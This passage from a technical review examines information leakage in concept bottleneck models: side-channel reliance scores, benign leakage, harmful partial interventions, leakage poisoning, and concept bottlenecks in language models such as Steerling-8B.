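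The reply also does not explain every loss of accuracy. On the clothing data, the true concepts allowed 60% accuracy, but CREAM scored 57.1% and the autoregressive model scored 52.3%, so both lost some accuracy that the concepts could have supported. On birds, the strong penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and average concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. Some of the fall in species accuracy may come from poorer concept predictions or from the penalty on genuine uncertainty.

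The objection is much weaker when the concept set is complete. With the full set of bird concepts, Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model. On the clothing data, adding three concepts about the season completed the set and raised CREAM's accuracy without a side channel from 57.1% to 92.3%, almost the same as the 92.7% of a network without concepts.

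## Side channels and the argument that some leakage is harmless

Hybrid and residual models deal with an incomplete concept set openly, by adding a side channel that carries other information to the label predictor.

The earlier task with four equally common birds shows how this works. The crow and the larger raven are black, and the other two birds are brown, one of each size. Suppose that "large" is the only named concept. The model also computes an unnamed unit z from the photograph, and predicts

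ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

No annotation specifies what z should encode, so only the species labels shape it. If z encodes whether the bird is black, f can identify all four species, and correcting "large" changes the size without affecting the colour. But z could also encode the species itself, in which case f could ignore "large" and correcting it would have no effect on the prediction.

A hybrid model puts its unnamed units beside the concepts, and one label predictor uses them all. A residual model computes one score from the concepts and adds a second score that comes directly from the input. If the concepts give "raven" a score of 1.2 and the second score is −0.5, the total is 0.7. Debot and Marra show that many other designs fit the same formula:

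p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. In a concept embedding model, z consists of the two vectors for each concept, and in the Deep Concept Reasoner, z is the generated rule.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

A model's predictions can remain unexplained even when its label predictor is easy to read. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear layer that receives several concepts and one unnamed unit. If the unit contains the label, the layer can put all its weight on that unit. A reader can follow this calculation but can't learn from it why the model predicted that label.

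Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures how often this kind of reliance matters. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with z replaced by a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. If 600 of 1,000 test images keep their prediction, the score is 60%. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of 60% with 95% confidence. (The paper's own example gives an interval of only 2 points either way, which is too narrow.)

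The score needs a baseline, as F1 does for discovered concepts. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 80% of inputs with its side channel on and for all of them with it off. It scores 80% even if it never uses a concept. On digit addition, where most possible sums are wrong for any pair, Debot and Marra use a stricter version that requires all outputs to agree.

They tested five kinds of model on digit addition and on CelebA, where the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive from the other attributes. All the models used hard concepts, so the concept values themselves could not leak. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those with neural label predictors on digit addition, where the side channel was unnecessary because the digits determine the sum.

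The Deep Concept Reasoner did badly in a different way. Debot and Marra present its scores only as graphs, which show that on digit addition it could be either very accurate but completely reliant on its side channel, or independent of the side channel but very inaccurate. As explained earlier, a single fixed rule per sum is too limited for this task. Debot and Marra's version used product logic and did not make the concepts compete for relevance, so these results may not apply exactly to the original model.

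They also turned the score into a training penalty on the difference between the two predictions. With this penalty, the models with neural label predictors learned to add digits without their side channels. On CelebA, a linear model's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and its largest weights for "young" moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Corrections also became more effective. But when the concept set is incomplete, the penalty cannot replace the missing information, so a developer can only choose how much accuracy to give up.

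### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. This applies to both side channels and extra information in the concept representations.

The argument assumes that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that language models do not solve this, since bottlenecks with machine-generated concepts are still less accurate than ordinary networks. The lower accuracy is weaker evidence of incompleteness than it looks, because inaccurate concept predictions or a sparse label predictor can also reduce accuracy when the concept list is complete.

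The next premise, that an accurate model needs the missing information from somewhere, follows from the definition of completeness. Concluding that the model should use that information also requires assuming that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this a weak assumption and cites user studies in support. The assumption is reasonable for many products, but a hospital or a court might prefer a less accurate model whose every decision it can check.

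The last premise is that leaked information need not spoil interventions. Concept embedding models leak heavily, yet on the bird data with 22 concepts they responded to corrections about as well as independently trained models, or better. Other leaky models, including large hybrid models, joint models with logits, and embedding models trained without simulated interventions, barely improved or got worse. With all 112 concepts, all of these models improved when corrected, though some only slightly. So leakage can prevent useful interventions, and the question is why it does so in some models and not others.

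### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is a definition of benign leakage. It splits the representation of each concept i into a part C̄_i, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual R_i, which does not. R stands for all the residuals together, Ĉ_−i for the representations of all the other concepts, and C_−i for their true values. The leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

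- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information about the answer that the true concepts lack. Localisation means that a concept's own information about the answer is in the part that a correction changes.

In the bird example, "large" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If z records "black", it supplies that bit, so sufficiency holds. Once z is known, the size output supplies one more bit, the same amount as the true value of "large", so localisation holds. If z recorded the species instead, sufficiency would still hold, but the size output would add nothing to z, and localisation would fail.

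A model that perfectly separates a concept from a missing fact can still fail the localisation condition when the two interact. In the hidden-bit example, where the answer is "yes" only if c and u both equal 1, a model could store c in one unit and u in another. The unit for c gives 0.5 bits of information about the answer once u is known, but c alone gives only 0.31 bits.

It is difficult to optimise localisation directly, because the mutual information of large vectors is hard to estimate. Sufficiency is easier. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss to training, which the model calculates after setting every concept to its true value:

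L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

For a photograph of a raven, the training procedure replaces the predicted value of "large" with 1, leaves z as the network computed it, and measures how well f predicts "raven". If f can represent the true probabilities, the lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts and the residuals are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

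The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept part of the representation, so it cannot establish localisation.

For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. The true concept values are always available in the same places when the model calculates this loss, so using them is simpler than encoding the same information again in the residuals.

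In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck, chose 22 of its units, and overwrote them with the true concept values when calculating L_int. After training, the units' own outputs predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting the units improved the network's answers. But L_int still needs concept annotations, so it can't be used to train a model that has to discover its concepts.

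### The test on birds

In the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units to an independently trained model, which served as the leak-free baseline. The last column repeats the overlap described earlier, which is the average number of top-five inputs per species shared with an independent model.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top five |
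|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid model was almost 26 points more accurate, predicted concepts about as well, and gained more from corrections. The same loss restored the benefit of interventions in the embedding and logit models that had lost it, and hybrid models showed the same pattern on four more datasets. On one of these, with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop them from memorising the images.

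The overlap in weights is weaker evidence about the model's reasons. It shows that the hybrid model gives the same concepts high weights, but not how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. Many units with small weights can contribute more than five with large weights, and even one unnamed unit with a small weight can matter if its values are large. The accuracy figures show that the unnamed units must matter, because on at least a quarter of the images the hybrid model is right and the leak-free model is wrong. An SIS would measure the reliance on these units more directly, but the comparison does not include one.

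### How a correct correction can do harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, challenged the definition of benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga is also one of the paper's authors. They define intervention harm as the change in average loss when someone sets a group of concepts S to their true values:

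η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse.

Their theorem shows that this can happen even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. To illustrate the proof with the bird example, suppose z is true if the encoder classified the bird as large or the bird is black, but not both, and false otherwise. The label predictor can then recover whether the bird is black by comparing z with the size output.

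Now the encoder misclassifies a raven as a small bird. The bird is black and the size output is "small", so z is 1. The label predictor correctly infers "black" and predicts "crow". An expert then corrects the size to "large". Since z is still 1, the label predictor now wrongly infers that the bird is not black and predicts the large brown bird.

To measure the harm, Verghese and colleagues use a numerical outcome, which in this example would be

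Y = large + b × black

with b greater than 1. Let p be the probability that the encoder gets the size wrong. Before the correction, each such mistake causes a squared error of 1, so the average is p. Afterwards, each causes a squared error of b², so the average is b²p. The harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases.

"Arbitrarily large" therefore depends on the scale of the outcome. Increasing b also increases the variance of Y, which is (1 + b²)/4. Relative to that variance, the harm is

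4p (b² − 1) / (b² + 1)

which is always less than 4p. With p = 0.05 and b = 10, the harm is 4.95, or about 20% of the variance. The share of wrong answers does not change at all, because the model is wrong with probability p both before and after the correction. The violation of sufficiency also depends on p, and shrinks to zero as p does. The closer this example comes to meeting both conditions, the smaller its relative harm must be.

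The theorem still shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. With the same numbers, the average squared error rises from 0.2% of the variance to 20%. But the theorem is a stronger argument against the definition than against training with L_int. A network that stored "black" directly in z would have a lower L_int than one that used this code, so the loss should discourage the code.

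The problem arises because z stays fixed when the expert corrects the size. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a correction can change the unnamed variables too. The paper reports that its model is more accurate than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, and that interventions remain effective.

### Correcting only some concepts

L_int measures performance only after someone has corrected every concept. A user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct only a few. If two mistakes cancel out, as the flipped bits did in the xor example, correcting just one can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This can happen even with a complete concept set and no leakage.

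Verghese and colleagues propose a monotonic loss to prevent this. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct and then one more. The penalty is

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

If the extra correction lowers the loss from 1.2 to 0.9, the penalty is zero. If it raises the loss from 0.9 to 1.0, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model might reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

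They first trained 10,500 small models on synthetic data with five named concepts and checked all 120 orders in which the concepts could be corrected. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state, where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. L_int removed the harm once all five concepts were correct, but some remained at intermediate steps. Adding L_mono reduced the largest intermediate harm by up to 99.7%. Corrections did harm more often when the answer depended more on unnamed concepts.

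The experiment on the bird data used 80 sets of 50 concepts drawn from the 312 original attributes. For each set, three hybrid models with 32 unnamed units were trained, and the same 512 random orders of correction were tried on all three.

| Measure | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that passed through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm along the way, average over concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
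| Species accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The percentages make the problem look worse than it was, because Verghese and colleagues count a state as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001. Under L_int, the worst state raised the loss by an average of 0.0054, which lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.5%, for example from 0.500 to 0.497. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, which lowers that probability by about 2%. These are averages over all the test images, so improvements in some images could offset larger harm to others.

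Setting all 50 concepts to their true values also helped these models little, reducing the average loss by only 0.0019 with L_int. The unnamed units probably supplied most of the information needed to predict the label. Each attribute label also came from a single crowdworker, so some of the "corrections" may have been wrong. Corrections could never harm a model whose predictions didn't depend on its concepts, so a low harm score is desirable only if corrections also help.

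### Unfamiliar inputs

Leakage does more harm when the input differs from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied images with random black and white specks, among other changes. A person can often still recognise the concepts in such an image and correct the model. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting every concept replaces everything the label predictor receives, so the noise no longer affects the answer. In a model with a side channel, the unnamed information still comes from the noisy image and can keep distorting the answer. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

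One proposed minimum standard for interventions is that, after someone corrects a group of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that receives only the true values of those concepts. Most models that used leakage to cope with incomplete concept sets did not meet this standard on noisy images.

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use the extra information only when the input looks familiar. Each concept has two fixed vectors, one for when it holds and one for when it does not. The network adds an image-dependent residual r(x) to each, scaled by how certain it is about the concept:

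v = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a concept prediction with probability p. The model keeps 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.10, and none at p = 0.5. Noisy images tend to produce less certain concept predictions, so the model uses less of their residuals. Another loss trains the label predictor to work from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, and training also drops residuals at random.

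The table gives accuracy on clean images before any corrections, with a quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Joint bottleneck with probabilities | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 88.7% |

MixCEM lost little accuracy on clean images and benefited much more from corrections on noisy ones. On the incomplete animal data, its accuracy was up to about 48 percentage points higher than the embedding model's, and up to about 41 points higher than that of a version trained specifically for interventions. It also did better on blurred or distorted images, and on bird images that lacked the link between bird and background present in the training data.

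It did not make the models robust without human help. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds before corrections and the embedding model 24.1%, compared with over 74% for both on clean images. MixCEM also fell below the minimum standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on face photographs, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels. They also warn that the method may fail when the image is so damaged that an expert cannot judge the concepts either. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image, in which case most of the misleading residual would remain.

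### Which objections to leakage survive

Whether leakage ruins interventions depends largely on where the model stores the extra information. If the information is in the concept's own value, a correction erases it, and training with the L_int loss does not fully solve this. Espinosa Zarlenga found that, with only nine animal concepts, joint models trained with this loss were more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell at first as concepts were corrected. Separate units or embeddings can keep the information through a correction. Even then, training has to prepare the label predictor for corrected concepts, and developers should test both partial and complete corrections.

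The objection that leakage hides a model's reasons is much stronger. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining the true label with explaining the prediction. A leak-free model's concepts may not explain why a bird is a raven, but they do explain why the model predicted "raven", because the label predictor received nothing else. In a hybrid model, two birds with identical concept values can get different predictions for reasons users cannot see.

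A good response to corrections doesn't show that a model's reasons are visible either. The ordinary network in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment also improved when corrected, although it had no bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the concepts of a leaky model can still be a useful partial explanation, provided that users know it is partial. They could use an SIS, reported with a suitable baseline, to see how often the rest of the explanation changes the answer.

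Leakage is unsafe for some uses. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading patterns, but points out that all neural networks have this problem. That is true of the predictions a model makes on its own, but leakage poisoning also weakens the safeguard that concept bottlenecks are supposed to offer, which is that an expert can correct the model when it misreads an input. The noise experiments show this failure clearly in several leaky models, and show that MixCEM's design can greatly reduce it. The experiments used photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, with dataset annotations in place of experts, so the size of the risk in medicine is still unknown.

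## Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. No practical list of concepts covers everything needed to make that choice. Labeling a text as a positive restaurant review does not determine whether the next word should be "the", "soup" or "delicious", which also depends on grammar, names, facts and everything written so far. A concept bottleneck that generates text therefore needs an unnamed channel beside its named concepts. Like the hybrid models described earlier, it may come to rely on that channel alone.

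### Orthogonality losses

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, placed a concept layer in the middle of a generative model. The layer contains known concepts, which the model learns from annotations, and an unknown channel for everything else. The rest of the model generates its output from both. They report that steering, which means changing a concept's value to change the output, worked better than all the baselines they tried and was ten times as effective in some cases. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) objects that such models need expensive training from scratch.

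To keep the two channels apart, training adds an orthogonality loss. A common version penalises the cosine similarity between the known vector k and the unknown vector u:

cos(k, u) = (k · u) / (‖k‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine similarity is zero when the vectors are at right angles, but such vectors can still contain the same information. Suppose k = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1) when a concept holds, and k = (−1, 0) and u = (0, −1) when it does not. The cosine similarity is zero in both cases, yet u alone is enough to determine whether the concept holds. The rest of the model could therefore use only u, and a user's correction to k would then have no effect on the output.

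*The Illusion of Control* (2026), which studies text generation, includes an orthogonality term in its training objective but acknowledges that the term is always zero in its design, whatever the model learns. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) uses orthogonality to separate named concepts from one another, but an unnamed channel can still copy them.

Penalising covariance is a stronger test because covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across many examples. In the example above, the covariance between the first number in k and the second number in u is 1, so the penalty would detect the copy. But it would miss a less direct copy, such as when u is 2 or −2 with equal probability if the concept holds, and 1 or −1 with equal probability if it does not. The covariance is then zero, but the absolute value of u still reveals the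 concept.

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the cosine loss to models that fill in missing amino acids. Their models have 718 concepts, such as molecular weight, and up to 3 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the loss does not guarantee separation, and also train the concept layer independently to reduce leakage.

Perplexity, a measure of prediction quality, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model had a perplexity of 3.20 on a set of antibodies, compared with 2.97 for an ordinary model of the same size. Steering it changed the chosen property about three times as much as steering other models that accept desired properties as input. The property moved in the right direction, but this result doesn't show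 which other properties changed with it.

### Classifying text and generating it

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built separate systems for classifying and generating text. The classifier predicts only from named concepts. It adapts the label-free pipeline described earlier to text. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model replaces CLIP in scoring them.

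Before training, a "correction" step sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the one ChatGPT proposed the concept for. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over four datasets, and the results were either within 0.6 points of an ordinary model's or slightly above them. But the step also adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. If "overpriced" comes from the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price still gets a zero for "overpriced". The detector-grounded image models described earlier had a similar flaw. Sun and colleagues present the step as fixing wrong labels, and their main experiments do not test how much of the gain comes from leakage.

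In one test edit, switching off the concept "overpriced" changed the classification of 2,726 restaurant and business reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews said something was overpriced, while the other 564 apparently did not.

The generator starts from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and adds two parallel layers, a concept layer and one without named concepts. A linear layer then uses both to score every possible token. The concepts are the dataset's classes, such as sports and business for news articles.

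To keep concept information out of the unnamed layer, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from that layer's output. At the same time, they train the layer so that the classifier gives every concept the same probability. They discard the classifier after training. The table shows how often steering produced text of the requested class, according to another classifier, and the perplexity of the generated text, measured with the original Llama model.

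| Dataset | Concepts | Steering success with adversary | Without | Perplexity with adversary | Without | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

The adversarial training clearly makes the named concepts matter more, but its effect on fluency is less certain. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity unimportant because incoherent text can reach about 500, but perplexity on Yelp reviews was twice that of the ordinary model.

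Like covariance, a linear adversary can miss nonlinear relationships. When u is ±2 if the concept holds and ±1 if it does not, the best linear classifier under the usual cross-entropy loss gives the concept a probability of 0.5 for every value of u, so the layer would pass the test while still containing the concept. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) also reports that adversarial classifiers are difficult to train because their gradients can vanish or become unstable. A new, non-linear classifier trained on the finished layer would be a better check, but Sun and colleagues' main results do not include one.

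They also do not report how much of each token's score comes from the named concepts. There are only 2 to 14 of these concepts, so the unnamed layer must supply most of the wording. The steering test checks for the requested class, so it would not show whether changing a news article's topic also changed its tone or accuracy.

### Steerling-8B and its concept labels

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, Steerling-8B, developed at the company Guide Labs. The model has 8 billion parameters, 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. It is a diffusion language model that starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It then uses the finished blocks as context for the next one. Initial training used 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text and synthetic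 questions and answers based on it, and a further stage used 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code.

No existing list of concepts covered so much material, so the researchers built one automatically.

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model from the company Mistral described each passage with tags, producing about 14 million different tags.
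2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates reduced the list to its final size.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and in 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable idea. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

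There is less evidence that the labels on individual passages are right. On new passages, a Mistral model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant weakly present and 3 moderately present. The same model had written the tags and names, so its ratings could repeat errors it made there. Human ratings in small samples from earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher.

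Training has to cope with labels that say a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not where. The model therefore combines its predictions for the tokens k₁, k₂, … into a probability for the passage:

k_passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the passage gets a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which the concept loss compares with the label.

### How Steerling-8B attributes an output to concepts

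At each position, the network computes a vector h. The concept module divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The term u is the same sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. After the further training stage, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at each position.

The score of a possible next token y is the product of h with that token's weight vector W_y, so it divides in the same way:

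score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

If "football" has an activity of 0.8 and its vector's product with the weights for "goal" is 1.5, it adds 1.2 to the score of "goal". Suppose that no other named concept is active, the unnamed concepts add 2.5 and the remainder adds 0.3. The score of "goal" is then 4.0. To explain a longer output, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a passage and rank the concepts.

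The exactness of this calculation is little evidence about the concepts, because ε would make up the difference even if every concept had a random vector. The three parts always add up to the original h, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix, so the module does not restrict what reaches the output. Training instead discourages reliance on ε by randomly switching it off. When the researchers removed ε from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy at choosing plausible endings for short passages levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with ε, so they kept it.

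Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of the output goes through concepts, rising to 89.3% after instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests. These figures include unnamed concepts. In the "goal" example, the score would be 3.7/4.0 = 92.5%, although the only named concept supplied 30%. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If named concepts added 5, unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the remainder added 1, the score would be 91%, although the total would equal the remainder. Readers of the explanations most need the share that comes from named concepts alone, which the paper does not report.

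Editing a concept at this point works only if ε stays fixed. With ε fixed, setting "football" to zero lowers the score of "goal" from 4.0 to 2.8. But if the model recalculated ε as whatever part of h the concepts left out, ε's contribution would rise from 0.3 to 1.5, and the score would return to 4.0.

### Leakage in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues consider leakage a possible failure, and give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution is correct, but its name doesn't describe everything it encodes. To discourage leakage, they initially replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, then gradually let the model use its own predictions, until it uses only those by the end of the further training stage.

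The paper does not measure whether the named concepts' activities contain surplus information of this kind. It measures the overlap between k and u, using a covariance penalty that is also part of training. The penalty was 1.91 after initial training, 1.55 after further training and 2.86 after instruction tuning, where lower is better. The overlap therefore increased after instruction tuning, although the paper's text describes a decrease. The penalty has no natural scale, so these values do not measure how much information the two parts share.

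The researchers argue that covariance is the right measure because the output layer is linear, but the choice among tokens is nonlinear. In the earlier example, u is ±2 when a concept holds and ±1 when it does not. If three tokens have scores of 3u, −3u and a constant 4.5, one of the first two scores highest when the concept holds, and the third scores highest when it does not. The output then depends on the named concept through u, although the covariance is zero.

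### Accuracy and scale

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The averages cover seven tests before instruction tuning and six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
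| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models' average before instruction tuning and about 26% afterwards, though the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those are small models from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison does not show whether Steerling-8B can match the best current systems. It also cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's early weaknesses to hiding too much of the text during training and to a shortage of mathematics and code.

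Their scaling experiments examine that penalty more directly by comparing small models trained with and without the concept module, both as diffusion models and as next-token predictors. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The module's share of the parameters does shrink, from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

The paper says this evidence covers three orders of magnitude of computation, but the listed compute budgets span a factor of only 31 for the small concept models and 17 for the ordinary models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models, which supports extrapolating the trend. The researchers did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts on the same data, so the performance penalty from using concepts at that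 size remains an estimate.

They also found that their interpretability measures improved with scale in the small models. The prediction for overlap was less reliable. One fitted curve predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B and another predicted 0.62, while the actual value was 1.55. Whether the large model did better or worse than expected depends on which curve is used.

### Steering Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues steer the network by adding a concept's vector to its internal state at several layers before the concept module, instead of replacing the concept's predicted value. They tested this on 72 concepts, using the Mistral model to rate the concept's presence and the text's fluency, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

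| Method | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after initial training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after initial training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after initial training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the text express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but also made it less fluent. Even after further training, steering's combined score was only about equal to the score from prompting the earlier model. The paper gives no prompting result for the later model and no steering results after instruction tuning.

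After initial training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers then trained the model to activate a concept when they added its vector, and to produce words associated with that concept. This made steering more effective without a clear loss on general tests. But after this training, successful steering is weak evidence about what a concept does in normal use, because the model has learned to respond to the intervention itself.

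To suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing", Madsen and colleagues subtracted its vector. This made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. They prevent this at the output by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept would have raised. Their main steering test rates only the target concept and fluency, so it cannot show whether steering also changes other concepts or makes the text less accurate.
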